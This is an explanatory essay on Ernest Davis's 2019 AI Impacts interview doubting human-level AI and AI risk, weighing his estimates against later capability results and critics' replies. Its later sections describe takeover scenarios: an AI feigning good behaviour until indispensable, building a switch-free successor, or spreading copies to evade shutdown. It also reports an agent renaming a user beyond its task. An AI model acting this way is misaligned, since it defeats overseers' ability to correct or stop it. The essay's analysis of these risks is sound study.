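# Ernest Davis's 2019 AI Impacts interview: his doubts about human-level AI and AI risk, and how they have fared

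## What Davis told AI Impacts in August 2019

Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science at New York University, studies how to give machines common sense, the everyday knowledge of time, objects, causes and people that nearly everyone has and rarely states. On 9 August 2019, he spoke by phone with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run future of AI. They discussed whether advanced AI is dangerous and whether people should already be working on the danger. Davis thought there was a real danger of people misusing AI, but that the danger was otherwise very small.

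Davis was responding to the worry about autonomous AI risk, which is harm from an AI acting on its own aims, as distinct from harm by people who misuse AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for it since the 2000s, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a milder version. In outline, the argument is that AI first reaches human level, matching people across the full range of mental tasks (many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI). It then becomes a superintelligence, far more capable than any person at nearly all of those tasks, and if its aims are wrong by that point, people may be unable to stop it. The worst outcomes are called existential risks. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2021), gives the common definition: a risk of human extinction,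 or of something that reduces humanity's possibilities about as drastically.

Davis's background is in an older tradition of AI than the one that now dominates the field. According to his curriculum vitae, he has a mathematics degree from MIT and a 1984 doctorate from Yale, and has worked at NYU since 1983. His book *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* (1990) is about writing commonsense knowledge in a form that programs can reason with, and NYU's *Faculty Profile* still lists automated commonsense reasoning among his interests. In 2015 he published a critical review of Bostrom's book. A month after the call, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Rebooting AI*, which has a chapter on trust that covers some of the same topics as the interview.

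Long (2019) wrote in the interview's introduction that AI Impacts had approached Davis for his expertise in AI and for the review. Robert Long, who conducted the call, was a researcher at the group. Katja Grace described the group's work in AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) as partly research and partly organizing what is known so that it is accessible. Long and his colleague Asya Bergal were collecting the views of people who were relatively relaxed about advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* (2020) gives the purpose of the series as exploring arguments that advanced AI will be "safe by default", that is, without special effort by people who work on AI risk. Davis was one of five interviewees.

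Long asked Davis the same question the other interviewees got, whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort now on work meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI.

### Where he would put the effort

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis began by giving work on AI risk "very low priority" compared with the nearer risks of computer technology. He considered cybercrime and cyberterrorism far more pressing, along with the chance that somebody would exploit the insecurity of everyday devices connected to the internet, which he called one of his bugaboos. Later in the call, he said fake news was the most urgent question of the moment, and a hard one, because it is not obvious how to stop bots from spreading it without infringing free speech. He also said that an adversary might seize control of all the cars connected to the internet and use them as weapons,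 and that autonomous weapons needed political action.

Davis had already thought about these examples before the interview. His *Writings for a general audience* lists a *New York Times* article on AI and fake news that he and Marcus published in October 2018. He was still speaking about the short-term risks of AI in January 2024, when he gave a talk listed on his curriculum vitae.

Davis also thought that the fears of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to a lesser extent Russell's, were misdirected, as were their remedies. Russell proposes building machines that remain unsure what people want, so that they have a reason to keep checking. Davis found this "too clever by half" and thought it missed what the real problems would be.

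By 2019 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI had their own safety teams, and Long asked Davis about them. Davis replied that he hadn't followed their work very closely and didn't want to criticise it specifically; he assumed that much of it was good. His objection therefore applies to the published arguments he knew well, and hardly at all to the laboratories' day-to-day research.

Davis proposed familiar remedies for the problems he did take seriously. He called the problem of AI systems doing the wrong thing through inadvertence and incompetent design "a very large one". He wanted to handle it as engineers handle everything else, by assuming that parts will fail and building in safety features. He also considered abuse by bad people very serious, and thought it needed a political solution, "like all problems involving bad human actors". When Long asked whether making powerful AI safe would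 take a lot of research money, Davis said he would put the effort into law and regulation.

He also wanted researchers to leave some things alone. The first was robots that can cheaply reproduce themselves. They weren't technically feasible in 2019, but he thought they might become so. He compared them to the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, because anything that copies itself and has no predators becomes a nuisance. The danger hardly depends on intelligence. A superintelligent replicator would survive better but be harder to build, and a dumb one that copied itself fast enough would still do the damage.

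The second was any machine its builders have reason to suspect is conscious. Such a machine would raise questions about whether switching it off is ethical and what its owners owe it. Davis preferred to keep programs as tools that people may use as they choose. On this point he spoke for himself, not for Marcus.

Davis described himself as more conservative on both counts than many people in AI safety. In his view, they assume that self-replicating and self-aware robots are coming and try to design them safely, whereas he thought research "shouldn't go there at all". He didn't know whether people would be wise enough to hold back, but he hoped so. This is an odd position for someone AI Impacts had recruited as an optimist, and it means his low estimate of the risk depends partly on restraint he wasn't sure people would show.

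### Two estimates, and the arithmetic that connects them

Long asked Davis for the probability that advanced AI, without significant extra effort, poses a significant risk of harm. Davis at first resisted the question, objecting that AI poses no risk if nobody does any more work on it. He then restated it as a question about what would happen if the AI safety institutes disappeared, nobody bothered with regulation, and those in power did as they liked. He said advanced AI might well be a significant threat in that case, but he assigned almost all of that probability to misuse. He thought it fairly likely that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm "to some extent or other".

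Davis then gave the estimate for which people cite the interview. He put the "probability that autonomous AI is going to be one of our major problems" over "the next two hundred years" at "less than one in a hundred".

Davis gave his other estimate, about timing, only when Long asked what lay behind the first. He said it would surprise him if AI matched people's abilities "across the board" within 50 years, or by 2069. His reasons were that nobody knew how to give computers common sense or how to represent meaning, and that the field lacked a good theory of learning. Deep learning, the field's main method, trains large neural networks on data instead of relying on hand-written knowledge, and it did not seem to him to be aimed at those problems. Even if the field changed direction, he expected the solutions to take decades.

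It is tempting to run the two estimates together and conclude that Davis saw little risk because he thought human-level AI was far off. Some arithmetic shows why that can't be most of the story. Write H for the arrival of human-level AI by 2219, and M for autonomous AI being a major problem by then. The probability of M is at least the probability that both happen:

P(M) ≥ P(H) × P(M given H)

Dividing by P(H), and putting in his figure of under 0.01 for P(M), gives

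P(M given H) < 0.01 / P(H)

Davis never gave a value for P(H), the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2219. If P(H) is 50%, his figure implies a chance of under 2% that human-level AI becomes a major problem once it arrives. If P(H) is 90%, that chance is under about 1.1%. The timeline alone could explain Davis's figure only if P(H) were very low. Someone who thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of becoming a major problem, for example, would have to put P(H) under 2%. Davis spoke of decades of work after a turnaround, so he doesn't seem to have thought arrival was that unlikely.

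The chance of a late arrival does lower the figure somewhat, since an AI that arrived in 2210 would have only nine years to become a problem before the forecast period ends. But the 1% also has to cover autonomous machines well below human level, including runaway replicators, which leaves less of it for human-level AI. On balance, the low number rests mainly on Davis's belief that such machines would be manageable. The reasons he gave Long were that intelligence does not by itself confer power, that people can build machines with an off switch, and that a machine with common sense would see the point of not doing monstrous things.

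The phrase "one of our major problems" is vague. Davis didn't say whether he was measuring problems by deaths, money or how much attention governments would have to give them, and a problem may stop ranking as major simply because worse ones appear. He also didn't make clear what "autonomous" covered. If it included every accident in which nobody meant harm, the estimate would be hard to reconcile with his remark that badly designed AI is a very large problem, so he probably meant machines acting on purposes of their own.

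Still, a major problem, however defined, is a much lower bar than extinction. By Davis's own account, fake news was a major problem in 2019. Giving autonomous AI less than a 1% chance of becoming a major problem is therefore a bolder forecast than giving human extinction the same odds, and events could count against it long before any catastrophe.

### What would change his mind

Near the end Long asked what concrete evidence would move him, and Davis named three developments.

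One was startling progress toward understanding "in a broad sense", such as a program that could answer questions about a story or a film. In that case, he said, his timeline would change and the safety problem would become harder. By the arithmetic above, the change in timeline alone could raise the risk estimate only from 1% to 2%. That assumes P(H) rose from one half to certainty and the chance of trouble after arrival stayed at 2%. The estimate would rise further only if the machines looked harder to manage or people had too little time to prepare.

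Another was the discovery that some types of AI system "inherently turned toward single minded pursuit of malevolence or toward their own purposes". He called this an empirical question, and thought it wildly unlikely but not unimaginable. The word "inherently" would exclude a system that schemes because someone told it to, but might include one that picks up unwanted aims from a common training method. Davis gave no rule for deciding.

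The last was a social one, that people might start developing such things uncontrollably. He sounded less sure about human nature than about machines. He could understand people who hack for money, but he was surprised by how many do it for the challenge or out of mischief.

### The other four interviews

The other interviewees were Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, both doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University. AI Impacts had chosen all of them as relative optimists, but they disagreed widely about the value of safety work. Gleave said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* that people should put a lot of effort into it, partly because so few were doing it. Hanson, whose view was closest to Davis's, argued in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was probably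 the wrong time for such work, since people would later know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it.

Their numbers differ even more. Gleave gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm if nobody made additional safety efforts. The nearest equivalent for Davis is the 1–2% derived above, which is at least thirty times smaller. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra help from those who worry about the far future. That leaves about a 10% chance of such an extinction, which is much worse than a major problem. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of the four conversations, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future (the average over possible futures, weighted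 by likelihood) by roughly 10%, and thought that concerted work might halve that loss. In 2021, on AXRP, he guessed 10% or 20%.

These figures all measure slightly different things. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had collected such estimates and complained that everyone seemed to include different things in the "risk". For example, the interviewers had asked Shah about things going well by default, but his 90% later circulated as the chance that AI would be safe, and elsewhere as the chance that it would not cause extinction. Differences in wording could explain some of the gap between Davis's and Gleave's estimates, though probably not the full factor of thirty.

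Shah gave about a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, while Davis would have been surprised to see it within 50. Hanson expected it to take at least a century. He also distrusted estimates like Davis's in general, observing that AI researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years, but gave a date about twice as far off when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs to machines.

Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that the interviewees' optimism often came from a belief that AGI would develop gradually and that developers would fix problems as they found them. Shah gave this as his main reason, arguing that systems that improve step by step should fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, and that researchers would learn from the small failures. Gleave and Christiano made related points. Bergal wrote that all five interviewees seemed to expect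 progress without a sudden jump, but the supporting material in her notes comes from the four other than Davis, whom Long hadn't asked about it. Davis came closest to the subject when he said that a dangerous machine does not become a different kind of problem once it passes some set level of intelligence.

Davis's optimism therefore differed from the others', which relied largely on how developers would behave. Shah, for example, said that evidence about how people had handled earlier technologies could change his mind. Davis relied more on the machines themselves, and on engineers being able to design them safely because "we are here first". The evidence most relevant to his view is therefore how AI systems behave. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported that Christiano might change his views based on the same kind of evidence, namely whether future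 AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

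## Whether machines can understand, and the 50-year estimate

Davis based his 50-year estimate on the gaps he saw in the field's understanding of common sense, meaning and learning. He used "meaning" in the interview to cover what a computer takes in through vision as well as language. In the tradition he comes from, a program that understands a sentence about milk in a fridge should represent its meaning as a description of the situation, from which it can work out that the milk is cold and that somebody has to open the door to get it. Deep learning mostly skips this step. In what Davis called "end-to-end learning", a network goes from raw input to final answer and nobody specifies the steps in between. He wanted the field to change direction and work directly on meaning and commonsense knowledge.

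This argument depends heavily on the assumption that a method not aimed at common sense is unlikely to produce it. If training on enough text and pictures can produce common sense as a by-product, the field does not need to change direction, and the estimate need not include the decades of work he expected to follow that change.

### What other researchers expected

Davis was more pessimistic than many of his colleagues, though how much more depends on which question they answered. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), so the nearest surveys were three years before and three years after the interview. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 their combined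 forecast reached a 50% chance in 2060. In 2023 it reached 50% in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on the 2047 figure. Davis gave no probability, but he said he would be surprised, so he presumably put the chance well under 50%, and his 50-year period ends in 2069, nine years after the 2022 survey's date.

Other respondents gave dates for a similar-sounding milestone, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 one, and by that measure Davis looks like an ordinary respondent. The review attributes the gap between answers to the two questions to their wording, and adds that AI experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI. The surveys therefore can't show whether his estimate was unreasonable when he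 made it.

The median expert on a more recent panel expected AGI by 2050, also before 2069, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is an easier milestone than Davis's "across the board", which presumably included physical work as well.

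### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis had already seen his central assumption fail once, on a test he helped design. In 2012 he, Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge to test whether a program had common sense. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, though the grammar is the same. A reader gets both right by knowing that a thing has to be smaller than whatever it goes into. Guessing gets half the questions right.

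The designers chose and tuned each sentence so that it would probably be hard for an automated system. In *What has surprised me in computer technology*, Davis (2022) recalled that he had been "loudly assuring everyone" that the challenge was safe until language researchers turned to knowledge-based methods. Then in May 2019 the researcher Vid Kocijan emailed him that a system had scored 75%, and Davis jumped out of his seat. The system was a language model and did not use the knowledge-based methods he had thought necessary. By June 2022 the top systems scored over 90%, and Davis wrote that he had been "way overconfident".

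The email came three months before his call with Long, and he still told Long that deep learning was unlikely to solve the problem of common sense. This was consistent with a score of 75%, which is halfway between guessing and perfection. A network might reach it by picking up on regularities in the wording that have little to do with trophies or suitcases. The scores above 90% are harder to dismiss. Either the language models had acquired some of the relevant knowledge, or the challenge measured common sense less well than its designers believed. In both cases, Davis was wrong about which methods would fail. He later wrote a post-mortem with Kocijan and others, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" (2023), which he lists in *Surveys and commentary*.

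In his 2022 note, Davis also admits to other mistaken forecasts. Around 1984 he told his wife that they wouldn't live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix. In 2010 he would have bet at long odds that no machine could win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* within ten years; IBM's Watson won soon afterward. He did not anticipate that learning from large bodies of text would beat hand-written logic, and he still found it counterintuitive. A list of surprises will naturally contain mistakes, and Davis also named areas where computing had disappointed him, such as security. But the errors he reported about what machines would be able to do were all underestimates, which is a reason to discount his 50-year estimate somewhat, even before looking at newer evidence.

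### Watermelons, stories and films

When Long asked what kind of result would impress him, Davis pointed to his own paper, *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015), which proposed multiple-choice tests of things too obvious for schools to teach. He argued that ordinary exams would not work for this because they leave out what every child knows, which was the knowledge computers lacked.

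One of Davis's questions is whether it is possible to fold a watermelon. He expected a program to fail on it because folding a watermelon is impossible for no very interesting reason, so probably nobody had bothered to say so on the web. Another is where Ed was born, given that his father was in Boston and his mother was in Los Angeles at the time. Answering it requires knowing that a mother is present at her child's birth, a fact so familiar that writers seldom state it. Other questions require combining facts from separate sources, such as whether George can drink his milk after pouring a little bleach into it, as long as he avoids swallowing the bleach.

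He thought that at most a few of the questions would be easy for the programs of 2015. He made a partial exception for one that asks whether any horses owned by a farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive, and said he wouldn't be very surprised if programs could handle that kind of question within ten years. His reasoning fits a program that looks up facts people have stated much better than it fits a network that can apply what it has learned about melons and folding to a sentence nobody has written before.

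It is hard to say exactly when a machine passed this test. Davis had published sample questions but hadn't worked out how to run them as a formal challenge, and he didn't set a pass mark for the story and film questions he had mentioned to Long. Language models now routinely answer questions about simple stories. Film is less clear-cut because it depends on vision, where current models still make many of their sillier mistakes.

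### What Davis found when he tested the models

Davis kept testing the systems himself, and the results he got improved a lot over five years. In 2020 he and Marcus tried GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and found that it often misunderstood basic reality in ludicrous ways. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), Davis and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, tested GPT-3's successor on 105 original science and mathematics problems at high school and college level. The plug-ins let GPT-4 send work to a mathematics engine or write and run its own code. They helped significantly, but the model often had trouble putting problems in a form that would get a useful answer from them.

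In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) ran the same collection on a newer OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Adding up the fully correct answers gives about 90 out of 105, compared with 53 a little over a year earlier for GPT-4 with the code plug-in.

By the summer of 2025, Davis was struggling to find problems that were hard enough for AI models. For *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis 2025), he wrote new mathematics questions intended to be slightly unusual, and guessed that a capable college mathematics student with a computer would score 80–90%. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored about 83% with web search and 65% without it. Davis called himself "a notorious AI-skeptic who did his level best" to confuse the models, and he considered their success the main result.

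Most of the remaining mistakes were ones that people also make. One problem was to find every number x for which x × ⌈x⌉ lies between 32 and 50, where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to a whole number. The full answer has a positive range, from 16/3 to 7, and a negative one, from −50/7 to −6. Two of the three versions he tested left out the negative range, as many students would.

Davis couldn't explain why the web search option made such a difference. Only one answer showed any sign that the model had consulted the web, and that answer was wrong. He also warned that 20 problems were too few to draw a confident conclusion about the option's effect.

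### The 2025 essays with Marcus

His essays from the same year are much more negative than his test results. In January, Marcus and Davis (2025) wrote in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that most of the problems that had worried them in 2015 and 2019 remained unsolved. They also reviewed the popular shortcuts. They wrote that simulating physics, as a video game does, works only with an accurate model and precise information about the scene, neither of which people need. Training on huge amounts of text had removed GPT-3's specific mistakes, but new ones kept turning up. Video generators produced scenes that looked right at first but wrong on close viewing.

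Some of their examples are quite close to Davis's old science questions. In 2015 he asked how soon the earth would set for someone standing on the moon with the earth overhead (it never does). Nearly ten years later, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. It also confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing.

Marcus and Davis then predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well until there was major progress in common sense. They said this might take "wholesale revisions" in how researchers approach AI. They had some evidence from a trial of 175 office tasks, in which the best agent completed 24%. One agent that couldn't find the colleague it needed to message renamed another user instead.

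In July OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called this "awfully impressive". But they dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. They pointed out that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, in 1996.

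This judgment was soon out of date. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Many others had shared Davis and Marcus's doubts. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving any of those problems by 2040.

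### Easy questions and long tasks in late 2026

Current systems can clearly do hard things, so the better test of Davis's view is whether they are dependable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this, built at Google, with 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. For one prompt, a system must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

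The test is hard because of how it is scored. On a single try, the five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. They solved 100% of the families when one success among repeated tries was enough. The strictest measure counts a family as passed only if the model answers every variant correctly on every try, and the five models averaged 85.8% on it.

A model answers each of a family's four variants four times, giving sixteen answers per family. If it had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The actual average is far higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families. The models seem to have a limited number of weak spots and to be quite consistent elsewhere.

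Most of those weaknesses involve visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the most common errors included misjudging an object's position or direction and miscounting objects. Some of this concentration comes from the makeup of the test, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include pictures.

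The exam has two drawbacks for Davis's purposes. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on easy questions in general. The exam also has only 16 prompts on commonsense and physical reasoning, the subject Davis cared about most.

The research group METR measures something closer to what Marcus and Davis said about agents. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported that the best model had a time horizon of about five hours when Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, and that one released soon after reached about 12. She didn't take the second number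 literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new and harder set of tasks to estimate that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

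### How much of the argument survives

It is mostly true that deep learning passed the tests Davis specified in advance without the turnaround he said it needed. Language models solved the Winograd challenge. Agents can also finish a day's software work half the time, which counts against the January 2025 essay, even allowing for the difference between software and office work. Either the major progress in common sense happened within a couple of years, or agents could get that far without it.

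Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure models without external tools, and the best ones got nearly every question right on a single try. Davis's defenders might still argue that the models' success partly belongs to the older kind of computing, because they lean on outside tools, and his tests with plug-ins give this some support. But a calculator or a code interpreter contains no common sense. Davis had classed exact calculation as easy for computers in 2015, and the work he asked for concerned meaning instead.

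Davis has a better case on reliability. In the 2015 paper he predicted that AI programs would for the foreseeable future be "capable of superhuman calculations at one minute, and subhuman confusions at the next". A model that contributes to research mathematics and miscounts coffee mugs fits that description very well. Many of the remaining errors are visual, which also supports his case, since the meaning of what a computer sees was one of the barriers he named to Long. Still, an average of 85.8% on a test assembled from known failures suggests that the problem is shrinking and probably won't take decades to solve.

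A remark at the end of the 2022 note also undercuts Davis's timeline. He wrote that if current trends continued, the field might reach human-level AI without gaining any significant insight into language, science, rationality or human thought. He meant this as a complaint. But the barriers he gave Long in 2019 were mostly gaps in researchers' understanding, and those gaps may well remain. If machines can reach human level anyway, we can infer very little from the gaps about when it will happen.

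The estimate still has 43 years to run, but the reasons behind it have lost most of their force. Human-level AI might still be slow to arrive because of weaknesses in judgment, vision and physical work, but Davis's argument gives no particular reason to think solving these problems will take until 2069. No revision of the 50-year figure has turned up, nor has anything he published in 2026. The latest entries in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, a list Davis keeps on his website, date from July 2025.

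## Whether intelligence brings power, and whether AI can be switched off

Davis had two practical reasons for thinking people could control human-level AI: intelligence brings only limited power, and people could switch the AI off. These reasons matter more if human-level AI may come much sooner than he expected.

In the AI Impacts transcript, Davis attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to some extent Russell, the idea that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He thought this was simply incorrect. He said that if a genius from 2019 were put into a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him, however intelligent and knowledgeable he was.

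Yudkowsky's own wording in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) was milder. He wrote that "more powerful minds have bigger real-world impacts". Davis could accept that and still doubt that a more powerful mind would ever have enough impact to overcome everybody else.

### Davis's case against Bostrom

Davis (2014) had already made the argument in more detail in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. A computer's speed and memory are such quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis thought Bostrom's expectation of a quick jump from human level to superintelligence relied on this simplification.

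*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the equation at issue:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does most of the work on itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. Then

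dI/dt = cI / R

where c is a constant and R is the recalcitrance. If R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate, with no explosion. The equation therefore can't tell us whether the jump would be quick unless we know how R behaves near human level.

The forum reply conceded that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger if it had treated intelligence as a set of separate abilities. But it predicted fast growth anyway, unless all the abilities that matter for self-improvement ran into obstacles. This seems right, so Davis's point about a single scale weakens Bostrom's argument less than uncertainty about R does.

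Davis also doubted that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size led to humanity's spectacular rise. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

He wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do everything B can, provided you wait ten times as long. That is true, but it is relevant only when nobody is competing. The forum reply describes a company whose employees take a potion that lets them do the same work ten times faster, and predicts that the company would take over the world unless a rival got the same potion.

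### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger answered Davis in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger wrote that Bostrom had never claimed that an AI would be omnipotent. He argued that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power, and that an AI could have the same kind of advantage over people.

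He thought speed alone might supply it. Bostrom had written that it was physically possible for a mind to run at least a million times faster than the human brain, partly because transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Bensinger imagined a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human ones was that they worked at that speed. A million hours is about 114 years (Bensinger says about 115), so they would do more than a century of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years of it in a day.

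The weak point is the inference from hardware speed to thinking speed. A machine whose transistors switch a million times faster than neurons doesn't necessarily think a million times faster than a human scientist, since it may need far more operations to reach the same idea.

Bensinger also conceded in a note that thinking speed may not set the pace. If a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, the AI scientists have to wait until it exists, and people get more time to monitor them. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on construction and experiments that nobody can hurry, and the thinking becomes s times faster, then the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

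1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is one tenth and s is a million, the factor is just under 10. The fast machines might therefore have a fairly modest lead in a laboratory science, but they would keep much more of their speed in mathematics and software, where f can be close to zero.

### What the analogies leave out

Long brought up Bensinger's reply during the interview but misremembered it, according to a note in the AI Impacts transcript. He described a critic who thought he could gain a lot of power among the Romans just by knowing things they didn't. In Bensinger's actual reply, the time traveller goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. Davis said he had missed the reply or forgotten it, so he never responded to the stronger version.

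The two stories end differently mainly because of what each person brings. Davis's genius apparently arrives alone with nothing and thinks no faster than a genius normally does, so one spear is enough to stop him. Bensinger's traveller can bring weapons and medicine. But most of that advantage comes from technology that other people spent centuries developing, which an AI would still have to invent for itself.

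An AI built today would start in a different position from either of them, with computers it could already use and allies in the company that built it and among the customers who profit from it. Its operators could also run many copies at once. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

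Elephants can't do anything like this, so they are a poor guide. Bensinger argued that the routes to superintelligence Bostrom describes would be hard for biology to evolve, so we can infer little from their absence in nature. The village is a better comparison in one respect, because an AI depends on people for electricity and hardware much as the genius would depend on the villagers for food. But that dependence protects people only if they notice the danger and can cut off the supply.

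### An attack on a signature scheme

Cryptography is a good test of whether thinking brings power, since it needs almost no physical experiments and the world's banking and communications rely on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model looked for flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

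The model found an improved attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. It identified a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited, and exploiting it halved the effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

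Having more than one copy of the AI helped, because one agent rejected the key idea too early and another found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until both agreed. The researcher who oversaw them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

Anyone who can forge signatures can impersonate a bank or a software supplier without physical strength. The HAWK result is therefore evidence that intellectual work can produce leverage over the physical world, which Davis's village example makes hard to see. The result doesn't show that a machine could use that leverage against people. HAWK was not yet in use, its larger keys remain impractical to attack, and people chose the target and paid for the computing.

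Anthropic's other main result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, depended on people even more. The model at first responded that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to prompt it to keep trying. It then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct. Human checking limited the speed of the work, as the particle accelerator does in Bensinger's example, but an AI pursuing its own goals would have no reason to wait for people to check its results.

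### The off switch

Davis's other reason for confidence was that people could turn a dangerous machine off. In his 2014 review he wrote that "this is very easily done, since we are building them". He proposed putting a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that would cut the power when it received a certain signal. He suggested a small grenade as a more dramatic option. He thought the robot probably couldn't find out the details and certainly couldn't prevent the shutdown.

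By 2019 he allowed two exceptions. Turning off some systems might do too much damage, for example one running a power grid that would fail without it. And malicious people might deliberately build a machine with no off switch. He had considered both problems in the review. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and he did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

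The forum reply argued that a clever AI could get around the switch by behaving well until the world's infrastructure depended on it, or until it had built a second AI with the same goals and no switch. On this argument, the power grid would not be a rare exception that careful engineers could avoid, because the AI would have a reason to make itself indispensable.

The possibility of a second AI is more troubling for software than for robots. Davis's robot has one body, and it stops when the power goes off. A language model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Even inside one company, it may be running as thousands of separate jobs that different researchers started on different machines. To stop it, somebody has to know about all of them, and the company can't switch off a copy on someone else's computers. The largest models need a lot of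 expensive hardware, which limits where a copy could run, but there are many data centers.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

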